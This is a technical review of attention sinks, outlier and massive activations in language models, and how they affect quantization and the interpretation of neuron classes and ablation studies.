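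| Account | What the sink does | What should reduce sinks |
|---|---|---|
| No-op heads | Lets a head add almost nothing | Another way to switch the head off |
| Key bias | Absorbs spare attention through a nearly fixed key | Attention weights that don't have to sum to one |
| Over-mixing | Keeps the vectors of different tokens from becoming too similar | Fewer layers or shorter texts |
| Short-range bias | Lets a head ignore distant tokens | Training only on predictions late in long texts |
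| Compression | Accompanies the massive activations that compress representations in the middle layers | Preventing massive activations |

The no-op and key-bias accounts are compatible, since the first concerns a sink's purpose and the second how it works. Both predict that sinks will disappear if a head can give every token a low weight. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters that used unnormalized sigmoid attention instead of softmax. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) reports similar results on a toy task where the model has to respond only at a trigger token. At non-trigger positions, a single-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first token. A model with ReLU in place of softmax was about as accurate but put almost no attention on the first token.

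But letting the weights sum to less than one doesn't always stop a model from relying on the first tokens. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with an extra 1 in the softmax denominator, which is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are zero. On long text, its perplexity was 18.01 when it kept the first four tokens along with recent ones, but 29,214 when it kept only recent ones. Another model, trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text, needed to keep only that token along with recent ones. This suggests that a learned key may absorb spare attention better than a fixed score of zero, which favors the key-bias account.

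The gated models support the no-op account. Most sinks disappeared in these models even though their attention weights still had to sum to one, so softmax normalization seems to produce sinks mainly when a head has no better way to switch off.

The over-mixing account concerns the whole network rather than a single head. Attention blends information between tokens, and over many layers this can make their vectors too similar. For example, if each layer halved the differences between tokens, only about 0.1% of the original differences would remain after ten layers. A token can avoid this blending by attending to a token with a tiny value vector, which adds little information. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero and colleagues ran Gemma 7B with and without the special token that normally begins its texts. Without it, the other tokens' vectors were less spread out, and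 this gap grew with the length of the prompt. However, removing a token that the model normally receives could disrupt it in other ways.

If limiting over-mixing were the main purpose of sinks, models trained on longer texts should have more of them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found sink ratios of 42.1%, 46.3% and 46.0% in models with maximum training lengths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. The ratio did not increase after 1,024 tokens, which counts against a strong version of the account, though they measured it only on 64-token texts. Comparing models with different numbers of layers would be a better test.

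Sun, Canziani and colleagues favor the short-range account. They observed that, apart from the sink itself, heads with sinks attend mostly to nearby tokens. A head that needs only the last few words can put the rest of its attention on the first token, which keeps distant words from interfering. Their main evidence is that training without early predictions sharply reduced the sink ratio, to between 1.2% and 13.0% in four runs. The problem with measuring only the first 64 tokens applies to all four runs.

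A short-range head still passes on information from nearby tokens, while a no-op head passes on almost nothing. One could distinguish them by ablating each head's output at tokens where it attends mostly to the sink. If the loss hardly changes, the head was effectively off. Some heads may be short-range and others no-op.

According to the compression account, which Shi and colleagues attribute to Queipo-de Llano and colleagues, massive activations explain both sinks and the "compression valley", a stretch of middle layers where representations vary along unusually few directions. To see how one token can cause this compression, suppose the first token in a 1,000-token text has LLaMA2-7B's two massive values and every entry of the other tokens' vectors is about 0.3 in size. The first token then accounts for about 96% of the total squared length, so its direction dominates the collection. This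 account may describe standard models well, but the normalization runs show that sinks don't need massive activations.

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), Cancedda divided the directions of LLaMA2-13B's residual stream into bands according to how strongly the unembedding reads them. He found that the signals in the weakest band, which he calls dark signals because they barely affect the output, are essential for attention sinks. He therefore designed filters that remove other bands but keep this one.

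This band contains the same kind of direction that entropy neurons write to in the final layer. It makes sense for a sink's signal to be here, because the first token has to carry that signal through much of the network and still predict the second token, and a signal in these directions interferes little with the prediction. The finding shows where the signal is but doesn't explain its purpose, so it is compatible with any of the accounts in the table.

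### Gated attention in released models

Some released models already use such gates, including Qwen3.5 in its full-attention layers. Su and colleagues note that earlier work found these gates could eliminate both sinks and massive activations in transformers that use only full attention. But extreme values persist in Qwen3.5 and in the gated hybrids that Su and colleagues trained. Removing the gates from a hybrid's linear-attention layers made these values only moderately larger, even though this changed far more layers than adding a gate to its one full-attention layer.

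These results concern the size of the activations. Su and colleagues tracked the token that received the most attention, but every model has such a token, even one whose heads have no strong sinks. Determining whether Qwen3.5's gates have replaced its sinks would require measuring the sink ratio in its full-attention layers, and ideally comparing it with that of a version trained without gates.

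## Why do outliers make language models hard to quantize, and what helps?

Outlier dimensions and massive activations make a model harder to quantize. Most models use 16 bits for each weight and activation. At that size, the weights of a model with 175 billion parameters take at least 350 GB. Quantization replaces these numbers with integers of 8 bits or fewer, which saves memory and lets GPUs use faster integer arithmetic. Rounding does little harm when the numbers that share a scale are similar in size, but a single extreme value can make the scale too coarse to represent the others precisely.

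### Rounding by the largest value

The simplest method, absmax quantization, divides all the numbers by a step size $\Delta$ and rounds to the nearest integer:

$$q_i = \text{round}\left(\frac{x_i}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max_j |x_j|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

With $b = 8$ bits, the integers run from −127 to 127. The computer stores the integers and the step, and recovers each number as $\Delta q_i$.

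Suppose the values lie between −1 and 1. The step is then $1/127 \approx 0.008$, so rounding changes no value by more than 0.004. If we add one value of 100, the step grows to 0.79. Every value below 0.39 in size then rounds to zero, and 0.5 rounds to 0.79. With 4 bits, the integers run only from −7 to 7, so the same outlier raises the step to 14.3 and all the ordinary values round to zero.

Giving each dimension its own step would stop a large dimension from affecting the others, but it doesn't suit the hardware. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, explain why. If token $t$ has step $\Delta_t$ and column $j$ of the weight matrix has step $\Delta'_j$, the output is

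$$Y_{tj} \approx \Delta_t\,\Delta'_j \sum_k q_{tk}\,q'_{kj}$$

where $k$ runs over the dimensions. The GPU computes the sum in integers and rescales once at the end. A step that differed between dimensions would have to stay inside the sum, which would slow the calculation down. In practice, each token can have its own step, but each dimension can't.

The two kinds of extreme values therefore do different damage. When each token has its own rounding step, an outlier dimension still coarsens the rounding of most tokens because it is large on most of them, while a massive activation affects only its own token. The fastest schemes use one step for all tokens, so a single massive activation coarsens the rounding of the whole text.

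Quantizers usually round the normalized vector that enters a matrix multiplication, not the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, the larger massive activation is about 55 after normalization (ignoring the learned scale), while an ordinary token's entries have a root mean square of 1. If all tokens shared one step size, it would be 0.43 with 8 bits, which is coarse, and 7.9 with 4 bits, which would round nearly every entry of ordinary tokens to zero.

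### Keeping outliers apart

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) traced the failure of 8-bit rounding to outlier dimensions. They set the magnitude cutoff in their definition at 6 because protecting values at or above it was enough to stop the loss of quality. They chose the minimum shares of layers and tokens so that their smallest model had exactly one outlier dimension.

As model size increased from 6 billion to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of tokens with outliers rose from 35% to 75%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model had about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions. The increase looks sudden when plotted against model size but is smooth when plotted against perplexity, so 6.7 billion is specific to these models and isn't a general threshold.

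Their remedy splits each matrix multiplication in two. It first finds every dimension with at least one value above 6. It multiplies those dimensions by their weights in 16 bits and all the others in 8 bits, then adds the two results. More than 99.9% of the values still use 8 bits. The table gives perplexity on web text:

| Parameters | 32-bit | 8-bit, one step per matrix | 8-bit, separate steps for tokens and weight columns | Separate steps, outliers in 16 bits |
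|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 35.84 | 25.83 |
| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 16.55 | 16.82 | 15.93 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.98 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 14.13 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 16.48 | 12.45 |

Plain 8-bit rounding made the 13-billion-parameter model perform worse than the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Using separate rounding steps recovered only part of the loss, as expected if outliers affect most tokens. Plain rounding also greatly hurt the smallest model, which recovered when its outliers were kept in 16 bits, so outliers can hurt small models too.

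Deleting the outliers makes the model's predictions much worse. When Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% when they did the same to an equal number of random dimensions.

Although the method came from work on outlier dimensions, it should also protect massive activations, because a single value above 6 puts a dimension in the 16-bit group. Its main drawback is speed. When Xiao, Lin and colleagues timed OPT-13B on four texts of 256 tokens, the model took 237 milliseconds with this method and 153 without quantization.

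### Moving scale from activations into weights

SmoothQuant keeps everything in 8 bits. It divides each dimension of the activations by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the matching row of weights by the same factor, so the product doesn't change:

$$XW = \big(X\,\text{diag}(s)^{-1}\big)\big(\text{diag}(s)\,W\big), \qquad s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

The researchers estimate the largest activations from 512 sample sentences. They can usually build the division into the preceding normalization step, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

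Suppose a dimension's activations reach 64 and its weights reach 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the factor is 8, so both reach 8. This makes the activations easier to round and the weights harder, which helps overall because weights start out much more uniform. Moving all the difficulty to the weights would create outliers there. For OPT-175B, values of $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

Plain 8-bit rounding cut OPT-175B's average accuracy on four tasks from 71.6% to 32.3%. The fastest version of SmoothQuant reached 71.1%, and LLM.int8() reached 71.4%. Plain rounding cut the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, which is almost the same size, only from 68.2% to 64.2%, so size alone doesn't determine how much harm outliers do.

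SmoothQuant handles outlier dimensions by dividing each one by a single factor on all tokens, which works because the same dimensions are large on nearly every token. This doesn't suit a massive activation. A factor large enough to reduce it on the first token would also shrink that dimension on all the other tokens, where its values were already ordinary.

Shifting the difficulty from activations to weights no longer works well at 4 bits, because neither has precision to spare. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) cites comparison figures in which Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rises from 5.47 at 16 bits to 83.12 with 4-bit SmoothQuant.

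### Rotating the residual stream

QuaRot spreads each outlier over all the dimensions. If $Q$ is a rotation matrix, then $QQ^\top$ is the identity, and

$$xW = (xQ)(Q^\top W)$$

A two-dimensional case shows how this helps. Let the activations be $(10, 0.6)$ and the weights $(1, 2)$, so the output is 11.2. With 4 bits the step is 1.43, and 0.6 becomes zero. Now multiply both by

$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{bmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{bmatrix}$$

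The activations become $(7.50, 6.65)$ and the weights $(2.12, -0.71)$, and the output is still 11.2. The step is now only 1.07, and the activations round to $(7.50, 6.42)$. Rotating these back gives $(9.84, 0.76)$, so the small value survives, although not exactly. (This $H$ also includes a reflection, which makes no difference here.)

The gain is much greater in a real model with 4,096 dimensions, where an outlier of 100 contributes only $100/64 \approx 1.6$ to each entry. QuaRot uses a larger version of $H$ called a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size, and randomizes the signs.

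To rotate a whole model, Ashkboos and colleagues first merge each normalization step's learned scale into the next weight matrix. They then multiply the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the residual stream by $Q$, and every matrix that reads from it by $Q^\top$. The rotation doesn't interfere with RMSNorm, which divides by the vector's length, because rotating a vector leaves its length unchanged. They do this before the model runs, so it adds no computation at inference.

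The MLP's hidden layer needs separate treatment because a rotation can't pass through the activation function. QuaRot rotates the neurons' values after the activation function, while the model runs, and builds the reverse rotation into the output matrix.

With weights, activations, and stored keys and values all quantized to 4 bits, QuaRot gave Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 6.10. Llama-2-70B's perplexity rose from 3.32 to 3.79, and its average accuracy on six tasks fell from 77.1% to 76.0%. At 8 bits, the losses were negligible.

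*SpinQuant* (2024) learns the rotations instead of drawing them at random. With 4-bit weights and activations, a 70-billion-parameter model averaged 71.0%, compared with about 35% for plain rounding. The version without Hadamard rotations at run time reached only 61.0%, which suggests that large values inside the blocks matter as well as those in the residual stream.

### Rotation can make massive activations harder to round

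A Hadamard rotation works better than an arbitrary random one at 4 bits. Xiang and Zhang (2024), in *DFRot*, found that nearly all of the difference comes from tokens with massive activations. They kept those tokens' activations in 16 bits, often fewer than one token in a thousand, and quantized the rest to 4 bits. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text with 4-bit weights, activations and stored keys and values:

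| Model | Random rotation | Hadamard rotation | Random rotation, massive tokens in 16 bits | Hadamard rotation, massive tokens in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.68 | 6.37 | 6.30 | 6.30 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.96 | 6.27 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 6.00 | 5.51 | 5.38 | 5.40 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10.54 | 8.20 | 7.83 | 7.82 |

Without rotation, a token with massive activations can be rounded accurately if it has its own step size. One or two entries hold nearly all of its vector's length and are rounded almost exactly, and the entries rounded to zero were already tiny. Rotation spreads this length over thousands of entries, each with its own rounding error. On ordinary tokens, both kinds of rotation reduced the error about equally.

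The Hadamard matrix probably does less harm because its entries all have the same magnitude. It turns $(10, 0)$ into $(7.07, 7.07)$, which 4 bits can represent exactly. A rotation by 20 degrees gives $(9.40, 3.42)$, and 3.42 rounds to 4.03.

Xiang and Zhang then adjusted the rotation to minimize the rounding error, giving extra weight to the tokens with massive activations. This lowered LLaMA3-70B's perplexity by nearly 1 point compared with QuaRot. Rotation therefore mainly addresses outlier dimensions, and a poorly chosen rotation can make massive activations worse.

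### Protecting sink tokens

Quantizing the stored keys and values, known as the KV cache, saves a lot of memory on long texts, but an error in a sink token's key affects every other token. Suppose a head gives the sink 95% of its attention, and rounding lowers the sink's score by 0.5. The sink's weight falls to 92% and the ordinary tokens' share rises from 5% to 8%, so the head adds 60% more of their content than it should.

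The usual remedy is to leave the first few tokens unquantized. *InnerQ* (2026) keeps a fixed number of initial tokens in 16 bits because finding the actual attention sinks would take extra computation. *WUSH-KV* (2026) transforms the cache to make it easier to round, but still keeps a full-precision window for sinks.

*KVSink* (2025) points out that sinks can also occur later in a text. Fast attention software doesn't report the attention weights, so the method looks for extreme values in known dimensions, at the layer where they first appear, and protects the tokens that have them. Because it uses an activation statistic to predict which tokens are sinks, it should fail in models that have sinks without massive activations, such as those Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained with altered normalization. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) also searches for unusual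 tokens while the model runs and keeps their keys and values in full precision.

Protecting sinks isn't enough at very low precision. *Kitty* (2025) tested 2-bit key-value caches on Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B. Keeping the first 32 tokens in full precision recovered some accuracy, but a substantial gap remained. Using 4 bits for all the keys and 2 for the values came close to full accuracy and worked better than the reverse, so errors in the keys of ordinary tokens also matter.

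A related remedy confines massive activations to a prefix, which keeps them out of the text itself. *PrefixQuant* (2024) puts the tokens that most often develop massive activations before every input and stores their keys and values in full precision. Later tokens no longer develop extreme values, so they can all use the same quantization step. *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (2024) searches for a suitable prefix and then trains it. With 8-bit weights and activations and one fixed step for all tokens, this method raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points over the best earlier method. The size of the gain suggests that massive activations were the main problem in that setting.

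### Training models without outliers

Engineers could avoid these repairs if models never developed extreme values. Gates and changes to normalization can greatly reduce massive activations during training, but a model with a low peak activation may still lose accuracy when its values are rounded.

Chen and colleagues provide a limited test in their 2026 survey of open models. They rounded the activations of eight models to 8 bits at the layer with the highest peak, using one step for all tokens. They measured the ratio of the signal's energy to that of the rounding error, in decibels:

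$$\text{SQNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\hat x_i)^2}$$

Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose largest activation is 122, scored 29.1 decibels, meaning the error had about 1/800 of the signal's energy. Most models with medium or high peaks scored between 10 and 14 decibels (about 1/10 to 1/25 of the signal's energy). But two other Qwen3.5 models with fairly low peaks, 956 and 132, scored much worse than the 0.8B model. The shape of the whole distribution evidently matters too, so lowering the peak may not be enough.

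The researchers also tried capping all values at the 99.9th percentile. The signal-to-error ratio fell below 0.5 decibels for most of the models with medium or high peaks, so the error was nearly as large as the signal. In these models, a few extreme values hold most of the signal's energy, and capping removes it. Because those values dominate the ratio, it can be high even when the ordinary values have large errors.

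None of this measures how well a model predicts text after quantization. The Qwen3.5 models also differ from the others in more than their peaks, so their scores don't isolate the effect of training without outliers. The best test would compare two models quantized to 4 bits that differ only in a change that suppresses outliers.

### Are outliers still the main obstacle?

Outliers are largely a solved problem at 8 bits for the models in these experiments. At 4 bits, they still make plain rounding fail badly, but after rotation deals with the outlier dimensions, most of the remaining loss has another cause.

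With 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and a Hadamard rotation, LLaMA3-8B has a perplexity of 6.52. Reducing the activations to 4 bits raises it to 8.02. Keeping the tokens with massive activations in 16 bits lowers it to 7.67, which removes only about a quarter of the increase. The rest presumably comes mostly from the coarse rounding of ordinary values.

Giving smaller groups of values their own steps helps with both problems. In the QuaRot experiments, using a separate step for every 64 values lowered the perplexity of 4-bit Llama-2-7B from 6.10 to 5.88. Two newer 4-bit formats have this grouping built in, with one scale for every 32 values in MXFP4 and every 16 in NVFP4. An outlier of 100 would still cause values between −1 and 1 to round to zero, but only in its own group.

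The evidence on current open models is less complete. Gemma-3-27B's largest activation, 696,320, is more than ten times the largest number that the standard 16-bit format can hold, so even the unquantized model needs a format with a wider range. But raw peaks overstate the problem if the quantizer rounds normalized vectors. With 4,096 dimensions, no entry can exceed 64 after RMSNorm, before the learned scale is applied. LLaMA2-7B's peak of 2,557 already becomes 55 after normalization, so a peak 100 times higher could add at most 9.

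Chen and colleagues rounded the residual stream itself and deliberately left out rotation and prefix methods, so their results don't show how hard these models are to quantize with the best tools. Extreme values persist in recent designs, including the public hybrid models that Su and colleagues examined. Engineers still have to check each model, but a high peak alone is a poor reason to expect a large loss at 4 bits.

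### What rotation implies for interpreting dimensions

Rotation is also useful for understanding models. Before quantization, rotating a model changes its coordinates and removes the outlier dimensions without changing what the model computes, so those dimensions can't be essential to the computation.

The first token in LLaMA2-7B has values of 2,557 and −1,507. A Hadamard rotation spreads these two values across all entries, adding either about 16 or about 64 to the size of each. The token's other values add little, so no entry exceeds 100 after the rotation, and the token no longer meets the 2024 definition of a massive activation. It still acts as an attention sink in the same heads, because the rotation preserves the vector's length and its angle to every query direction, which is rotated too.

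The computation therefore depends on a direction in the residual stream, or sometimes a group of directions. In the original model, the direction happens to align with dimension 1415, so it is easy to find. Ablation results for single dimensions still hold, but they describe the effect of removing a direction. Zeroing dimension 1415 in the original model has the same effect as removing a particular mixture of all 4,096 dimensions in the rotated model. A researcher who looked only at single dimensions of the rotated model would probably miss this direction.

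This change of coordinates preserves the length of a vector, the angle between two vectors and the singular values of the unembedding, but it changes the kurtosis over a vector's entries and the number of dimensions above 6. A claim about function is safer if it rests on statistics that don't change.

Rotating the residual stream, however, changes an MLP neuron's input and output weights but not its activation on any token, so dead neurons stay dead and position neurons fire at the same positions.

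Individual dimensions still matter for explaining how training went or why rounding fails. Adam treats each dimension separately during training, which may be why extreme values line up with single dimensions, and the hardware rounds each one separately. Ordinary training probably wouldn't have produced the rotated model. But because the rotated model computes the same function, "dimension 1415" is only a convenient name for a direction when explaining what the model computes.

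## How reliably does a statistical class predict what a unit does?

Activation statistics can help researchers find units worth studying, but they don't always predict what those units do. OPT-13B has outlier dimensions that barely affect its predictions, and OPT-350M lacks the dead neurons found in larger OPT models. A class's reliability depends mainly on how researchers chose its members and what they compared them with.

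### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues looked for universal neurons by correlating each neuron's activations in one model with those of every neuron in four others trained from different random weights. A neuron's best match in each of the other models is the neuron with the highest correlation.

A high best match proves little by itself. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, and the best of so many candidates can look good by chance. Two models may also carry the same information in a layer but divide it among their neurons differently. To control for both, the researchers multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which works roughly like a rotation, and searched the resulting mixtures for a best match too. The difference is the neuron's excess correlation:

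$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with mixture $j$.

Suppose the other model has two neurons, which vary independently and by the same amount. If neuron $i$ behaves exactly like the first, its best match is 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees turns them into two equal mixtures and lowers the best match to 0.71, so the excess is 0.29. If neuron $i$ instead behaves like the sum of the two, its best match is 0.71 before rotation and 1 after it, so the excess is −0.29. The other model contains neuron $i$'s information in both cases, but a single neuron matches neuron $i$ only in the first case. Rotating a real layer mixes thousands of neurons, so the best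 match after rotation is usually much lower than 0.71.

With a cutoff of 0.5, 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2 Medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small count as universal. (The count of 1,253 neurons for GPT-2 Medium would be 1.27%, so one of the two figures is slightly off.) Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share. But Pythia-160M is about the size of GPT-2 Small and has nearly the same share as GPT-2 Medium, so size can't be the whole explanation. Gurnee and colleagues also found more near-duplicate weights in GPT-2 Small than in the other two models.

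Besides their large weights, universal neurons tend to have a strongly negative input bias, which helps explain why they fire rarely and have high skew and kurtosis. The bias keeps the input to the activation function below zero on most tokens, but the input rises far above its usual level when the neuron's pattern appears. One would expect this behavior from a neuron with a single, specific trigger.

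But a high correlation can also come from very few tokens. Suppose a neuron has a value of 50 on the first token of every 512-token text and otherwise varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. Two such neurons in different models have a correlation of about 0.83, even if their values on the other 511 tokens are unrelated. This may matter here because 105 of the universal neurons respond to the marker that begins a text. The rotated baseline corrects for this effect only if many neurons in the same layer also respond to the marker.

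### Cutoffs and continuous distributions

Nandan and colleagues repeated the experiment on the five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens instead of 100 million. After 300,000 steps, 11.33% of neurons were universal with a cutoff of 0.4, 5.71% with 0.5 and 2.41% with 0.6, so moving the cutoff by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the class. Their 5.71% isn't comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because they compared two models at a time instead of averaging over four. The label is fairly stable during training, since over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one.

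An arbitrary cutoff does less harm when the distribution has a gap near it. The six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, for example, are well separated from the rest of their layer. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* sorts neurons by whether the cosine similarities between their input and output weights exceed 0.5, a cutoff it calls somewhat arbitrary. The resulting classes are mostly not well separated. In the middle layers, many neurons form one large cluster that the cutoff splits, so two neurons with nearly the same weights can end up in different classes.

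Some selection rules return neurons even when the model has none of the kind they are meant to find. The rule that Du and colleagues used always returns ten "entropy neurons", so someone still has to check what those ten do.

### A few striking neurons

Researchers often find a class through one or two extreme examples, study those closely, and then describe the whole class based on them. *Understanding Gated Neurons* illustrates the risk with neuron 31.9634 in OLMo-7B. Its weights make it a depletion neuron, which should remove the direction for "again" from the residual stream. But on the token "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, its gate is slightly negative. This flips the sign of its activation, so the neuron adds the "again" direction instead. Its weights therefore predict its effect correctly only in some contexts.

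The paper concedes that its choice of six late-layer neurons could be called cherry-picking, since they were expected to be interpretable. The paper's classes had not yet been tested by ablation.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a milder mismatch in suppression neurons, which lower the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as years. These neurons fire far more often when the next token is a year than when it isn't, the opposite of what one might expect from their effect. The researchers suspect that the neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several of them together correct the model's estimate. The weights correctly showed the direction of the neurons' effect, but not when it occurs.

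Even a statistic that separates two groups well can be a poor way to find members of the rarer one. Suppose, in line with the OLMo-7B result from Avrahamy and colleagues, that half of all concept neurons have a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 95% of other neurons. In a layer of 10,000 neurons that includes 100 concept neurons, about 50 concept neurons and 495 others would be above that threshold, so only 9% of the neurons above it would be concept neurons. If the layer had 1,000 concept neurons, the figure would be 53%. (Some of the "others" might have a clear meaning that nobody has catalogued, so the true figure could be higher.) High kurtosis is still useful for narrowing a search, but it doesn't establish that a neuron represents one concept.

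Selecting and testing neurons on the same data adds another bias when the statistic is a noisy measurement. If none of GPT-2 Small's 3,072 final-layer neurons affected the loss on rare tokens, the largest measured effect would still be about 3.5 standard errors above zero. Measuring the top neurons again on new text removes this bias. Statistics computed only from the weights have no sampling noise, but the neurons they select can still be peculiar to one training run.

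### What a control has to match

An ablation result means little without a comparison, and most papers compare ablating their class with ablating random neurons. This rules out the possibility that ablating any neuron would have the same effect, but it doesn't show which property of the class is responsible for the effect.

Weight norm is the clearest example. At the same activation, a neuron with ten times the output norm moves the residual stream ten times as far. Suppose the stream has length 100 and two neurons with output norms of 1 and 10 both have an activation of 5, so they add vectors of length 5 and 50. If both vectors are perpendicular to the stream, the first neuron increases its length to 100.1 and the second to 111.8. Normalization divides by a number proportional to this length, so the first neuron shrinks the logits by about 0.1% and the second by about 11%, even if both write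 in directions that don't directly affect the logits.

Gurnee and colleagues compared their entropy neuron with controls that differed from it in both of the properties that might matter, weight norm and logit variance. The comparison shows that the neuron is unusual, but can't separate the effect of its large weights from that of its direction. Controls with equally large weights and ordinary logit variance would have been more informative.

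Stolfo and colleagues also used random neurons, but they compared each entropy neuron with itself by freezing the normalization's denominator. Large weights alone can't explain why this removed most of the effect. A control matched for vector length would still help, because the effect through normalization can grow with the square of the length, while the direct effect grows roughly in proportion to it. A long vector could therefore have a larger share of its effect pass through normalization than a short one in the same direction.

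In the experiments by Tighidet and colleagues, GPT-2's entropy neurons have larger weights than the random neurons they are compared with, which favors finding an effect. Llama-3-8B's entropy neurons have smaller weights than the random ones, so if activations are similar, an effect in that model is harder to attribute to weight norm.

Matching the norm isn't enough either, because a neuron with a large output vector may hardly vary. For mean ablation, the quantity to match is the average distance by which ablation moves the stream,

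$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|a_i - \bar a_i|\,\big]\;\|w_{\text{out},i}\|$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar a_i$ its average. Controls should also come from the same layer and, for neurons that fire rarely, have a similar activation frequency.

Closer matching of controls is practical. When Stolfo and colleagues tested induction heads, they matched the control heads for layer and attention to the first token, so they could rule out both as explanations.

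### How ablation can mislead

Zero ablation can push a dense neuron far from its usual activations, and mean ablation can do the same to a neuron with two typical values. For example, a position neuron that alternates between 0 and 10 has a mean activation of 5, a value it may never take on a real token.

Tighidet and colleagues repeated their experiment on false statements in prompts, using several replacement values. The table gives the share of answers whose source changed when they ablated the entropy neurons. The percentile in brackets shows where that share falls among the shares from ablating 100 random sets of other neurons.

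| Model | Mean | Median | Most common value | Three standard deviations below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% (98) | 0.2% (99) | 93.8% (100) | 0.5% (100) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% (92.5) | 0.1% (74.5) | 0.1% (68.5) | 0.1% (96.5) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% (91) | 0.5% (92) | 0.5% (87) | 11.1% (99) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% (99) | 1.1% (99) | 1.3% (98) | 1.2% (99) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% (99) | 0.1% (84) | 0.1% (60.5) | 0.9% (87) |

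The results are much the same whichever replacement value is used only in Phi-1.5. In Llama-3-8B, the entropy neurons are among the most influential sets when their activations are replaced with the mean, but close to typical when the most common value is used. In GPT-2 Small, using the most common value changes nearly every result. Each neuron often takes its most common value, but setting all the neurons to those values at once may create a combination that never occurs when the model runs normally. The paper concludes that the entropy neurons' effect ranks in the top 1% compared with random sets across models. With mean ablation, this is true in Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B and nearly true in GPT-2 Small, but not in Mistral-7B or Pythia-1.4B.

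Ablation can also understate what a unit does, because other units may duplicate it. Suppose two neurons each add 4 to the correct token's lead over its only rival, for a total lead of 8. Ablating either one leaves a lead of 4 and raises the loss by about 0.02 nats. Ablating both removes the lead and raises the loss by 0.69 nats. Testing the neurons one at a time would suggest that neither matters much. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among universal neurons, and they warn that redundant paths complicate ablation studies in general.

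Later layers can also hide a neuron's effect. If an early neuron adds 3 to a token's logit and late suppression neurons cancel a third of the accumulated logit, ablating the early neuron removes both the 3 and the cancellation of 1, so the measured effect is only 2. Gurnee and colleagues link suppression neurons to earlier findings of this kind of self-repair. Final-layer neurons avoid most of the problem because no later block can respond to the change.

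Fixing a neuron at chosen values shows what the neuron can do but not how the model uses it, a limitation that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge for their entropy-neuron test. Showing how the model uses the neuron requires ablating it on ordinary text, where the model itself produced the activation being removed.

Nandan and colleagues' comparison of universal and other neurons has several of these problems. They used zero ablation on groups of very different sizes and didn't match the groups for norm. Zero is close to the usual value of a neuron that rarely fires, so zero ablation should do relatively more damage to the non-universal group, which fires more often. They found the reverse by a wide margin. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation and equal-sized groups would show whether the result depends on the method.

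### Tests on more models and on random neurons

For one result, Gurnee and colleagues analyzed every neuron in several models. In all five GPT-2 Medium models, neurons that promote a coherent set of tokens become more common after the model's halfway point, and suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. The pattern largely held in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which use a different unembedding design. This is good evidence about how the weights are distributed, but the researchers tested few of these neurons by intervention.

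Other patterns don't carry over between architectures. Neurons that write against the direction they read are mostly in the early layers of GPT-2 but in the late layers of gated models, so someone using a rule based on GPT-2 would look for them in the wrong layers of a Llama model.

For entropy neurons, the replications by Stolfo and colleagues are the best test on models that were not used to define the class. The weights predicted the mechanism well in LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2 but only partly in Pythia and Gemma. *INTRYGUE* (2026), a paper on estimating a model's uncertainty when it answers from retrieved documents, adds a test of three models on a question-answering dataset. In each model, mean-ablating the top 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the generated answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer hardly changed it. Ablating induction heads also reduced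 the entropy neurons' activity in all three. The random neurons control for depth but not for weight norm, so the comparison is further evidence that the selected neurons affect confidence, but weaker evidence about why.

### Is the neuron the right unit?

A single neuron may not have one function to predict. Gurnee and colleagues take the small share of universal neurons as evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analyzing most of a network's behavior, though their results also show that the exceptions can be worth finding.

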